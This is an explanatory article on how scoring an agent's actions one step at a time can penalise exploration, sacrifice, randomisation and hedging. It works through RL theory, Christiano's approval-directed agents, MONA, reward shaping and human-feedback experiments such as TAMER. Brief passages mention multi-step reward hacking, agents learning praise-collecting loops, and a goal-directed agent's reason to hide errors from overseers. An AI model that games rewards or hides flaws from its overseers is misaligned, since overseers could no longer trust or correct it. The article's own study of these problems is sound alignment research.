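# How step-by-step human approval penalizes actions whose value only shows across a whole policy

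## What step-by-step approval is and what it can miss

Step-by-step approval trains or steers an artificial agent by having an overseer score each action separately, before or after the agent takes it, instead of scoring the finished job. The overseer may be a person or a model standing in for one. A single action is small enough to inspect, and scoring every action gives far more feedback than one verdict at the end. But some actions are good only as parts of a longer course of behaviour, and they look wasteful when inspected alone.

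Suppose a software agent has to repair a broken data job by evening. It can immediately edit the configuration file on a guess, or it can run a diagnostic test that occupies the machine for an hour and changes nothing. An overseer who scores every command sees the edit as a plausible change to a relevant file, but gives the test a low score because the job is still broken an hour later. After enough low scores, the agent edits on a guess every time. Most of the guesses are wrong, and the job is still broken that evening, when the test would probably have led to a repair in time.

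Something like this may already happen in practice. In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan (2026) trained a model to score each step of a software agent, using rules of thumb such as whether a command ran successfully, opened a relevant file or repeated an earlier one. The agent took the highest-scoring candidate at each step. On 100 real programming issues, it averaged 12.2 steps, compared with 15.2 without the scorer, and resolved 51 issues rather than 57. That difference of six could easily be chance, and Dihan does not report which kinds of step disappeared. But the scores barely differed between the issues the agent resolved (0.489 on average) and those it did not (0.482). Short-sighted scoring cannot be the only reason, because the training labels gave each action some discounted credit for what came after it. The rules of thumb also measured orderly behaviour, which is only loosely connected with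 fixing the bug.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, has terms that help explain what went wrong with the diagnostic test. OpenAI's *Part 1*, from an online introduction to the field, gives the standard definitions. A state is a complete description of the situation, and an action is what the agent does in it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in any state. A reward is a number the agent receives during a run, and the return is the sum of rewards over the whole run, often with later rewards discounted so that they count for less.

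Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the terms with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target. One possible policy is to heat whenever the room is below 70°F. Even here the reward lags behind the action that produces it, because switching the heater on at 60°F earns no reward until the room reaches 68°F.

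The action value, Q(s, a), accounts for that lag. It is the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following some stated behaviour, called the continuation, until the end. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the current policy might choose in that state. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better this action is than what the agent would do on average.

Invented numbers for the broken data job show how much depends on these definitions. The reward is 10 if the job works in the evening, minus 1 for running the hour-long test, with no discounting. An edit based on a guess succeeds with probability 0.3, and one based on the test's output with probability 0.9.

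| Action | Reward at once | Q if the agent acts on the test's output | Q if the agent ignores the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit on a guess | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Run the test first | −1 | 8 | 2 |

Suppose the agent guesses four times in five and otherwise runs the test and acts on the result. Then V is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4, so the advantage of the test is +4 and that of the guess is −1. The guess ranks higher if we judge by immediate reward. It also ranks higher in the last column, where the agent gives up reward to run the test and then guesses anyway. The test's value depends on what the agent does next, so an overseer who scores the test has to make an assumption about that, usually without saying so.

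The horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action's value in training, starting with the action itself. At a horizon of one, only the "reward at once" column matters. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend such short-sighted training for some future systems because a long horizon lets an agent learn undesired strategies spread over several steps, which they call multi-step reward hacking. Short-sighted training can still favour the diagnostic test if the overseer foresees what the test is for and scores it 8 on the spot, though the conditions for this depend on exactly what the rating measures.

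Human scores mostly enter language model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and collect people's preferences between alternative replies. They fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences, then adjust the first model so that its replies earn higher scores. In the usual set-up, as Lambert describes it, a whole reply counts as one action and the run ends there, because the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the reply. A "step" in RLHF can therefore be a page of text, and the score leaves out the rest of the conversation. A process reward model scores smaller units, the single steps of a solution or of an agent's run. Lambert points out that its labels tend to record whether a step is correct, which does not necessarily show whether the model is on the right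 path.

### Three uses of a score

A score on an action can be used as a training label, as the criterion for choosing an agent's next action, or as a permission the action needs before it can run. The same scoring error has different consequences in each use, but designers sometimes move a scorer from one use to another as if nothing changed.

When the approval score is used as a training label, it changes the policy. If a diagnostic test gets a low score, the agent will run such tests less often in every situation it treats as similar, including situations no overseer will ever see. Once the agent has stopped running these tests, there are few left to re-score.

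When the score only picks the next action, the model behind the agent doesn't change, so a misjudgement affects only one run. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Mid-Harness* for agents that type commands into a terminal. At each step a small model proposes up to eight commands, a verifier chooses one, and the system discards the rest. The verifier compares the commands with each other, which matters for actions like the diagnostic test. Kang and colleagues note that candidates may differ in purpose, with one diagnosing a failed command and another retrying it, and that scoring each alone means rating them on the same scale despite this difference. When the small model acted as its own verifier, the agent succeeded on 54.8% of runs if the model compared commands in pairs, 51.0% if it saw all eight at once, and only slightly more than 51.0% if it scored each separately.

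A reviewer who is asked for permission considers whether an action is acceptable, and seldom whether it is the best one available, so a slow but harmless test should pass. However, reviewers can stop paying attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stopped reading what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of these single requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. These figures do not establish that people judge plans better than steps, because most single commands are routine and deserve approval.

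Anthropic ran a controlled test of how well people judge individual actions. It had a clearly dangerous command slipped into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and since August 2026 Anthropic has been making that check the default in place of the user's approval. The check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Its verdicts are a reasonable basis for blocking actions, but they would be poor training labels for usefulness because they don't distinguish the guess from the diagnostic test.

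### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building an agent entirely around approval of its actions. His proposal, preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur predicts the ratings, Hugh usually doesn't have to give any, and the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in an instant.

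Christiano contrasted this with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever action best serves an objective that someone has written into it. Nobody has to write one for Arthur. Specifying a goal for a very capable agent would in principle require the overseer to evaluate entire futures, whereas Hugh has to judge only the next action, and Hugh's resources can grow along with Arthur's. The design also avoids lock-in. An agent with the wrong goal, bad starting beliefs or a faulty theory of how to decide may never correct the error, but Arthur will help repair its own design whenever Hugh approves of the repair.

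Christiano also argued that the design fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur works half-heartedly, and somebody notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from the people who would fix it.

Step-by-step approval limits how good an agent's actions can be, as Christiano acknowledged. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, but in chess we want good moves even when Hugh doesn't think they are good. Farquhar and colleagues give the best-known example, from Go. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, move 37 looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. If people had rated the move in advance, they would probably have ruled it out.

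Christiano's remedy was to give Hugh more time, powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Hugh could also rate the small choices Arthur makes while searching for a move, instead of rating the final move. The first worry on Christiano's list was whether all this would make an approval-directed agent as useful as a goal-directed one without an enormously powerful overseer. He called himself cautiously optimistic.

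The question is still open. The March 2026 post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* rejects the training methods that Christiano later developed but keeps the original idea and applies it to plans. The idea is attractive because today's overseer judges each plan, so a plan to deceive the overseer scores badly even if the deceived overseer would later applaud it. The post names two obstacles. First, no person can inspect the millions of plans that an agent considers, so a learned substitute has to do it, and its judgments may drift away from the person's. Second, the substitute has the person's gaps in knowledge, so it cannot assess a plan built on concepts the person has never met.

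### Four kinds of action at risk

Four kinds of action are especially likely to suffer when an overseer looks at one action at a time.

- Exploration is trying something in order to learn from it, and its value lies in better decisions afterwards, which are not there to see when the overseer scores the attempt.
- A short-term sacrifice accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, so that the cost falls on the action under review and the gain turns up under some other action's score.
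- Randomization means choosing by chance, usually so that nobody can predict the choice, and a single choice looks the same whether it came from a coin or from a habit.
- Hedging pays for protection against an event that usually does not happen, so that on most occasions the protective action looks like the inferior one.

These losses have two causes, which need different fixes. The first is that the overseer often knows too little to judge an action. The diagnostic test has a high action value whether or not anyone recognises it, and an overseer who understood the fault and knew how the agent would use the output would score the test correctly. More time, more expertise or a better view of the agent's intentions can recover this part of the loss.

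Kang and colleagues' experiment suggests how large that part can be. They changed only the verifier, keeping the same small model to write commands and the same method of choosing one from a list of eight. When the small model judged its own proposals, success rose from 50.0% to 51.0%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, as the verifier, it rose to 68.0%. The small model had therefore been proposing good commands that it failed to choose. The weaker verifier's errors fit this explanation, since even after training on the stronger model's verdicts, about two thirds of its clear mistakes concerned what a command would do or whether it would run at all in the current environment. All of this selection was still step by step, so in this setting a good deal of the loss came from judging single actions poorly rather than from judging them one at a time.

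Scoring actions one at a time misses other kinds of value, however well informed the overseer is. For example, suppose a guard can check one of two doors each night, and an intruder has studied the guard's habits. If the guard follows a predictable rule, the intruder uses the other door, but if the guard tosses a fair coin, the intruder runs into the guard half the time. An overseer who scores checking the left door higher than checking the right produces a guard who always goes left. Equal scores don't fix this, because always going left then earns the same approval as tossing the coin. The protection comes from the probability of checking each door, which is a property of the policy and can't be seen in either action alone.

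This second kind of loss does not arise in the standard setting of reinforcement learning, where the agent sees the full state and what happens next depends only on that state and the action taken. According to OpenAI's introduction, there is always an optimal policy in that setting that involves no randomness. The guard's problem lies outside it because the intruder responds to the guard's whole pattern of behaviour. When a score seems doubtful, a designer can therefore ask whether it would change if the overseer knew everything that follows from this one action. The diagnostic test's score would change, so the designer should work on improving the overseer. Knowing more would not change the score for the guard's choice of door, so the designer has to score something larger than the single action.

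## What a rating has to measure

An overseer who scores actions one at a time can still take long-term consequences into account. If each score measures everything the action leads to, an agent that always takes the top-scored action can do as well as any agent could.

### When the top-scored action is the best action

Farquhar and colleagues prove this for agents trained at a horizon of one. Their score has two parts: the immediate reward r(s, a), and the overseer's approval, which estimates how much the action improves future prospects. They call the approval ideal if it equals the expected value of the next state, s′, when an optimal policy takes over from there. The score is then

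score(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V∗(s′)],

where V∗ is the return of an optimal policy and E is the average over the states the action might lead to. Their theorem is that an agent that takes the top-scored action in every state follows an optimal policy.

In the proof, the right-hand side is the action value Q∗(s, a), which is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best return available in a state is the largest of these values, so the top-scored action keeps that return achievable. The same holds in every later state, so the agent acts optimally throughout. Training does not look ahead, so only the overseer's score accounts for later consequences.

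Ideal approval needs an overseer who knows the value of optimal play, and nobody knows that for a hard task. Learned substitutes are still crude. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports a small pilot in which the rate of intended behaviour was 11.9% with learned approval and 99.9% with exact approval. Heath attributes the lower rate to under-training.

A second theorem has a weaker requirement, that an expert with policy π values the next state by what the expert would achieve from there. The score is then Qπ(s, a), and Farquhar and colleagues show that an agent choosing the action with the highest score does at least as well as the expert from every state, whereas imitating the expert would only match the expert. The expert's usual action is always among the candidates, so the top score is never below the expert's own expected return. An agent that makes one choice by the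 scores and then hands over to the expert therefore does at least as well, on average, as the expert would have done alone. The same argument applies if the agent also makes the next choice by the scores, and so on to the end of the run.

### Ship or refactor

Suppose a programming agent has working but untidy software. It can ship now, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the run, or it can refactor, reorganising the code without changing what the code does. Refactoring gives a reward of −1, and the finished product then gives 10 if the agent continues skilfully or 3 if it continues clumsily.

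| What the overseer counts | Ship now | Refactor | Top-scored action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward only | 5 | −1 | Ship now |
| Reward plus a clumsy continuation | 5 | −1 + 3 = 2 | Ship now |
| Reward plus a skilful continuation | 5 | −1 + 10 = 9 | Refactor |

For a skilful agent, the bottom row gives the true values, and the agent loses 4 points if the overseer scores by either of the other rows. Scoring by the clumsy continuation is the harder mistake to catch. An overseer who does this has already looked ahead to the end of the job but assumed a clumsy agent would finish it, so telling the overseer to think about the long term would not help.

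The opposite error is to assume skill the agent lacks. A clumsy agent whose overseer scores refactoring at 9 will refactor and end up with 2, when it could have shipped and earned 5. If the agent continues skilfully with probability p, refactoring is worth −1 + 10p + 3(1 − p) = 2 + 7p. This exceeds the 5 from shipping when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. The overseer only needs to know whether p is above or below this threshold.

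Skill can also change during training. Suppose the skilful and clumsy continuations are two actions the agent can choose between after refactoring. The overseer would choose the clumsy one, and scores every action on that expectation. Once the code is refactored, only the last action remains to be judged, and the overseer correctly scores the two continuations at 10 and 3. Before refactoring, the scores are still 5 for shipping and 2 for refactoring, so the agent ships. It earns at least as much as the overseer would have, as the second theorem guarantees, but it misses the 9 it could have earned by refactoring and then continuing skilfully.

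Refactoring would get its 9 in a second round of scoring that used the improved agent's behaviour as the continuation. But an agent that always ships never reaches the refactored code, so in practice it may never learn to continue from there skilfully enough to change the score. This problem does not arise under the theorem's assumption that the agent learns from the scores in every state, including those it does not visit.

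### The weaker of agent and overseer

Christiano acknowledged in his proposal on Arbital that decisions are only as good as the weaker of agent and overseer allows. A clumsy overseer holding back a skilful agent is one case of this limit. The overseer's ability here means how well they can judge actions, with whatever time and help is available, not how well they can do the job. An overseer who would refactor clumsily earns 2 when working alone, but an agent that follows this overseer's scores will ship and earn 5.

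The limit is only an upper bound. A skilful overseer working alone would earn 9, and a clumsy agent that knew its own weakness would ship and earn 5. If the overseer scores the agent's actions as if the agent had the overseer's skill, the pair earns 2, less than either would earn alone.

Christiano also claimed that if Hugh, his imagined overseer, is coherent, an agent that takes the steps Hugh rates highly will behave overall in a way Hugh approves of, just as steps that maximize some quantity X produce behaviour that maximizes X.

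The overseer who expects a clumsy continuation prefers shipping at the first step, by 5 to 2. At the last step, the same overseer prefers the skilful continuation, by 10 to 3. But when comparing two complete runs, the overseer prefers refactoring followed by skilful work, by 9 to 5. The step ratings therefore produce a run that the overseer ranks below another that the agent could have delivered.

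The claim survives only if "coherent" rules this overseer out. It does so if the future assumed in rating one step has to be the future that the overseer's ratings of later steps would bring about:

score(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[highest score available in s′].

In a run of limited length, only Q∗ satisfies this equation everywhere, which we can show by working backwards from the last step. Christiano's claim then becomes the first theorem. His comparison with X requires the same thing, because steps maximize X overall only if each step's value includes what later steps will add. So he is right, but coherence in this sense is hard to achieve, and it also assumes that the agent can carry out the later steps the overseer would rate highest.

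### Four conditions for step scores to be enough

Step scores are enough if the objective is a sum over steps and the overseer looks far enough ahead, assumes the right continuation, and judges by what the agent can know.

**Long enough foresight.** This condition fails when the overseer doesn't look far enough ahead to see the gain from a short-term sacrifice. Looking somewhat further doesn't always help. Farquhar and colleagues built a small decision problem where an agent that optimizes one step ahead earns 91, the highest possible return, while one that optimizes two steps ahead earns −91. The two-step agent looks far enough ahead to be attracted to a bad path but not far enough to see how it ends, and the one-step agent avoids that path only by luck.

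Small errors about the future can also add up, because the agent may choose wrongly at every step. In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) show that if the estimated value of each state is off by ε, an agent choosing one step at a time can lose on the order of γε/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. For γ = 0.99, that is 99 times ε. If training instead counts k steps of real reward before it relies on the estimate, the loss is at most on the order of γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ), or about 9.5 times ε for k = 10. A designer can therefore make up for inaccurate value estimates with a longer training horizon.

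**The right continuation.** Ratings of exploratory actions often go wrong because the rater misjudges what the agent will do next. The diagnostic test, for example, was worth running only if the agent acted on the output. Ratings of short-term sacrifices such as refactoring can go wrong for the same reason.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several assumptions an overseer might make about what follows the action being rated. The overseer can imagine finishing the task personally, which is among the safest choices because it rewards no plan the overseer couldn't carry out. It is also the most restrictive, and would lead a clumsy overseer to rate refactoring a 2. The overseer can instead predict how useful the action will be given that the agent will continue the task. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right approach in many cases. An overseer can also leave the prediction to a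 research team or a prediction market, but their forecasts may show a high reward without revealing that the agent will earn it in an undesired way.

The best way to score a step may be to have a policy other than the one in training continue from it. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), a paper on step rewards for language models that reason, argues for measuring progress under a separate "prover" policy. The choice of prover matters because a very strong solver can recover from almost any bad step and a very weak one fails after almost any good step, so neither helps tell good steps from bad ones.

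**The agent's own information.** Overseers often know things the agent does not, which can distort their ratings of both hedging and exploration. In Christiano's example, the agent, Arthur, is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He believes that the overseer, Hugh, knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to the other, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving and 0.01 for staying put, so he drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should give the highest rating to the action that is best given what Arthur knows. Hugh should probably also make the ratings reflect the stakes, with a very low rating for driving onto an unsafe bridge and a small deduction for needless caution.

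*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows how a well-informed teacher can teach an agent to guess. In the four-door version of its puzzle, one door needs a code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their order changes every time. The agent's best policy is to learn the code. A teacher who can see the rewards opens the door that gives 2, so an agent that imitates the teacher picks among the three at random and averages −2/3.

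Ratings that reflect the stakes would solve the door puzzle, because the three doors would average −2/3 and the coded door 1, but they don't solve exploration. Suppose a machine has one of two equally likely faults. The right repair earns a reward of 10, the wrong one earns 0, and either ends the run. A test has a reward of −1 and identifies the fault, while waiting has a reward of 0 and reveals nothing. An overseer who knows the fault, and assumes that the agent will make the right repair next, scores the test at 9 and waiting at 10, while each repair averages 5 over the two faults. An agent that learns these averages will keep waiting. The same gap in knowledge affects agents that learn from demonstrations. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and Lu, 2024) points out that an expert who sees the full state never demonstrates the information-gathering that the agent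 needs.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which goals can be expressed as a sum of rewards over steps. It starts from the four standard axioms of expected utility, which require preferences to be complete, transitive, continuous and unaffected by alternatives that both options share. These axioms give every whole history a utility, but the reward for one step may still depend on everything that came before it. A fifth axiom removes that dependence by requiring that putting the same first step in front of two histories may scale down the preference between them but may not reverse it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly finds that summed rewards are enough only for preferences that satisfy an additivity axiom.

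The instruction "change both configuration files or neither" breaks the fifth axiom, because a change to the second file is good only if the agent has changed the first. An overseer who remembers the earlier change can still score the later one correctly. Randomization also breaks the axiom whenever its value lies in being unpredictable, as with the guard's choice of door, and in that case remembering earlier actions does not help the overseer.

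Whether hedging breaks the condition depends on the designer's goal. A sum over steps can represent the value of insurance if the designer wants only the highest average return. If the designer also wants to keep the chance of ruin below some limit, the average return no longer captures the goal.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Training can also add up the scores over a whole run instead of using each one alone. Even badly mistaken scores can then be harmless if they have a particular form.

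Reward shaping means adding bonuses to the reward so that an agent learns faster, but poorly chosen bonuses can change what it learns. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and the agent rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back then earn a net reward of 1, and the agent can repeat them forever.

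Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, a forward move earns 3 and a backward move loses 3, so riding in circles gains nothing. In general, without discounting, the bonuses sum to the potential of the final state minus that of the starting state, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. The intermediate potentials also cancel with discounting. If final states have a potential of zero, the bonuses add −Φ(start) to the return of every policy. The action values in a state all shift by −Φ(s), so their order stays the same.

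The potentials can be completely wrong without changing the best policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep revising its potentials throughout training. The only requirement it gives for runs of limited length is that every final state have a potential of zero. Otherwise an agent could gain extra reward by ending its run in whichever final state has the highest potential.

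The guarantee applies to the total bonus over a run, not to the bonus at each step, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in a state with potential −10 receives a bonus of −9 + 10 = 1 at every step. Over an endless run, these bonuses have a discounted total of 10, the same as under any other policy starting in that state. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

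The clumsy overseer's estimates can serve as potentials for the refactoring choice: 5 at the start, 3 after refactoring and 0 at the end. Without discounting, shipping scores 5 + 0 − 5 = 0, refactoring scores −1 + 3 − 5 = −3, and the skilful continuation scores 10 + 0 − 3 = 7. The refactoring step scores lower than shipping, but the complete refactoring run scores 4 more, which matches the true difference between 9 and 5. An agent trained on these scores would learn to refactor if training covered the whole run, but would learn to ship with a horizon of one step.

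These shaped scores are also the advantages of each action over a policy that ships at once and works clumsily after any refactoring. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantages of any policy, even a poor one, preserve the best policy when training adds them up. Action values lack this property, because adding them up counts the same future rewards more than once. Suppose shipping has a reward of 5 and the agent can first run a useless check with a reward of −1. The check has an action value of 4 and shipping afterwards has one of 5, for a total of 9, compared with 5 for shipping at once. With advantages, the check scores −1 and shipping scores 0, so the agent skips the check. Action values are right for choosing one action, but before adding them up, a designer has to subtract from each the value of the state in which the agent acted.

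Many step bonuses now in use have no such guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies reward functions written by language models and notes that they do not follow the potential form. Repeated bonuses can favour longer runs, and even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which run the agent prefers. *TACO* (2026) comes closer to the potential form by scoring tool use by the change in an estimate of the final outcome. But it applies these scores to whole runs and normalises them across groups of runs, so it presents the theorem as an argument for the design, not as a guarantee of the result.

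The protection also disappears as the training horizon shrinks. At a horizon of one, the agent picks the action with the highest expected r(s, a) + γΦ(s′), so errors in the potentials directly affect its choices. Sun and colleagues show that a one-step horizon is enough for the agent to act optimally if the potentials equal the true optimal values. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the trade-off at intermediate horizons, where a shorter horizon lets an agent learn from fewer samples but biases it towards the designer's estimates. A designer who shortens the horizon to prevent multi-step reward hacking therefore depends much more on the overseer's foresight.

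## What people score in practice and how training uses it

People who train agents usually press a key for good or bad, or pick the better of two clips. Designers seldom tell them what quantity this feedback stands for, so the designers have to guess. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) divide the training methods into two groups in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. Some methods treat the feedback as a reward, which rates only what has just happened, while others treat it as a value, which includes a forecast of later behaviour. Value-like feedback can represent an action value or an advantage.

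The diagnostic test for the broken data job had a reward of −1, an action value of 8 and an advantage of +4. An overseer could therefore reasonably punish it mildly, praise it strongly or praise it moderately, depending on which of these they score. Whether the agent learns the right lesson depends on how training uses that score.

| What the scores measure | The agent takes the top-scored action | The agent adds up scores over a run |
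|---|---|---|
| Reward | It ignores later consequences | It learns the task |
| Action value | It learns the task | It counts later rewards more than once |
| Advantage over its current policy | It improves, if it discards outdated scores | It learns the task, if the comparison policy stays fixed |

### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe their method TAMER, which leaves all the foresight to the trainer. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key for reward (+1) or another for punishment (−1), repeatedly for emphasis. People react a fraction of a second late, so TAMER spreads each key press over the recent actions that could have prompted it. It then fits a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how the trainer would score action a in state s. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction:

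a = argmax Ĥ(s, a).

Later scores have zero weight, so the horizon is one step and the discount factor γ is 0. Christiano's hypothetical agent Arthur works in much the same way.

A short horizon makes learning easier because the agent only has to predict scores, but it also means the trainer has to micromanage. The model records which actions the trainer likes and contains no separate description of the goal.

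Trainers can still teach a detour this way. In the standard mountain car task, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills before it can reach the top of one. Trainers have taught TAMER agents to do this, so they must have scored driving away from the goal above driving towards it at the right moments.

Other researchers had also used short-sighted training when the scores came from people. Knox and Stone note that discount factors are rarely below 0.9 with programmed rewards, but most earlier projects with human trainers used values between 0.7 and 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a score one second later counted for about 13% of an immediate one. Knox and Stone were the first to point out this pattern, and they traced it to how much people praise.

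### Why praise can produce loops

People who train agents tend to reward more than they punish. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal that Knox and Stone cite, 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments during the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst. Knox and Stone found the same in 45 of 46 trainers from their own earlier experiments, and the remaining trainer gave equal amounts. Eight of these trainers gave more rewards than punishments even though their Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game.

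An agent that adds up praise can do better by never finishing. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each step towards a goal, −0.5 for each step away and 10 for reaching it. An agent standing next to the goal can finish, which earns 10 and ends the run. It can also step away and back forever, earning −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 per round trip before discounting. With discount factor γ, the loop is worth (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²).

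| Discount factor γ | Finish now | Loop forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited |

The trainer in this example scores every step sensibly and gives finishing the highest score, yet a far-sighted agent avoids the goal. At γ = 1, no finite reward for finishing would change this. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. The trainer could prevent it by subtracting a full point for each step away, as potential-based shaping would require, but would then have to punish as much as praise.

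Knox and Stone first looked for the problem in the mountain car task. They modeled the scores that 19 trainers had given to short-sighted agents, then trained new agents on each model at different discount factors. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 1 all of them did. The agents trained at 1 failed the task while collecting more predicted praise than those trained at 0. However, the trainers had never seen agents loop in this way, and might have changed their scoring if they had.

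A second experiment, which Knox and Stone first reported in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, gave trainers that chance. Online workers taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each worker trained an agent with one of five discount factors, and training stopped after the agent had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Knox and Stone show the success rates only in a chart, but their group sizes and significance tests fit these counts of trainers whose agents reached the water all five times: 10 of 10 at a discount factor of 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. The groups were small, but the difference between 0 and 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006).

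Some trainers adapted to the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0, all of them gave more reward than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment. One trainer at 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. But adapting was often not enough. Of the 42 trainers' score models, 35 still contained at least one loop whose scores added up to a positive total, including half of the models from trainers who had mostly punished.

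If people gave only punishments, the agent could not gain reward by repeating a loop of actions. It would then end its run as soon as possible, which is fine if the only ending is the goal. If the run can also end in failure, and failure is closer, the agent can receive less total punishment by failing than by reaching the goal.

### Far-sighted learning in tasks that do not end

The loop is attractive because reaching the goal ends the praise. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone fixed this by sending the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal and letting it count the praise from the next trip. In the example above, if the goal is 19 steps from the start, a full trip earns 18 + 10 = 28, or about 1.5 per step. The loop earns 0.25 per step, so the agent keeps going to the goal.

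This worked in the grid, where 19 of the 23 agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the goal all five times, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. Success did not differ significantly among discount factors below 1, so trainers could teach a far-sighted agent about as well as a short-sighted one. Knox and Stone describe this as the first consistent success in training a far-sighted agent on live human scores.

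The far-sighted agents had also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone blocked the route each successful agent had learned, two cells before the goal. At a discount factor of 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way within 100 moves. One of 14 did so at 0.9 and one of 12 at 1, but none did at values below 0.9. When started from ten cells off the usual route, 18 of the 19 agents trained at 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. These agents may have visited more of the grid during training, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the step scores evidently contained information about the goal that a one-step learner did not use.

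The method depended on recalculating the value of every cell about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone used a planner that concentrated on cells near the agent, the average number of moves before the first arrival rose from 93 to 272. The agent assigned high values to cells it had already visited because they had received praise, so it kept returning to them and seldom reached cells the trainer had not yet scored. Knox and Stone therefore recommended short-sighted learning for practical applications at the time, and left far-sighted learning to research.

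### The same step can earn praise or punishment

TAMER assumes that a trainer's score depends only on the situation and the action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether the score also depends on the agent's past behavior.

MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green cells. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, and 50, labelled as praise and treats. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two runs, the "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, the "alright" dog took an unnecessarily long route around them, and the "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the "alright" route. The researchers compared the scores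 for the first step of that run, which was identical in all three conditions.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean score for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Scores varied widely within each condition, but scores in the "bad" condition differed significantly from those in each of the other two (p < 0.01 for each). The other two did not differ significantly from each other.

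MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that an advantage is a good model of human feedback, because it compares an action with the agent's current policy. This explains why participants praised the formerly bad dog. It explains the middle condition less well, since a dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of about zero, but participants gave it −18.3 on average. Participants probably also compared the step with a better route they had in mind.

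Both comparisons matter for actions that look bad on their own. When a capable agent tries an unfamiliar route to learn about it, an overseer may think the agent is doing worse than usual, but might praise a beginner for the same move.

### COACH and fading praise

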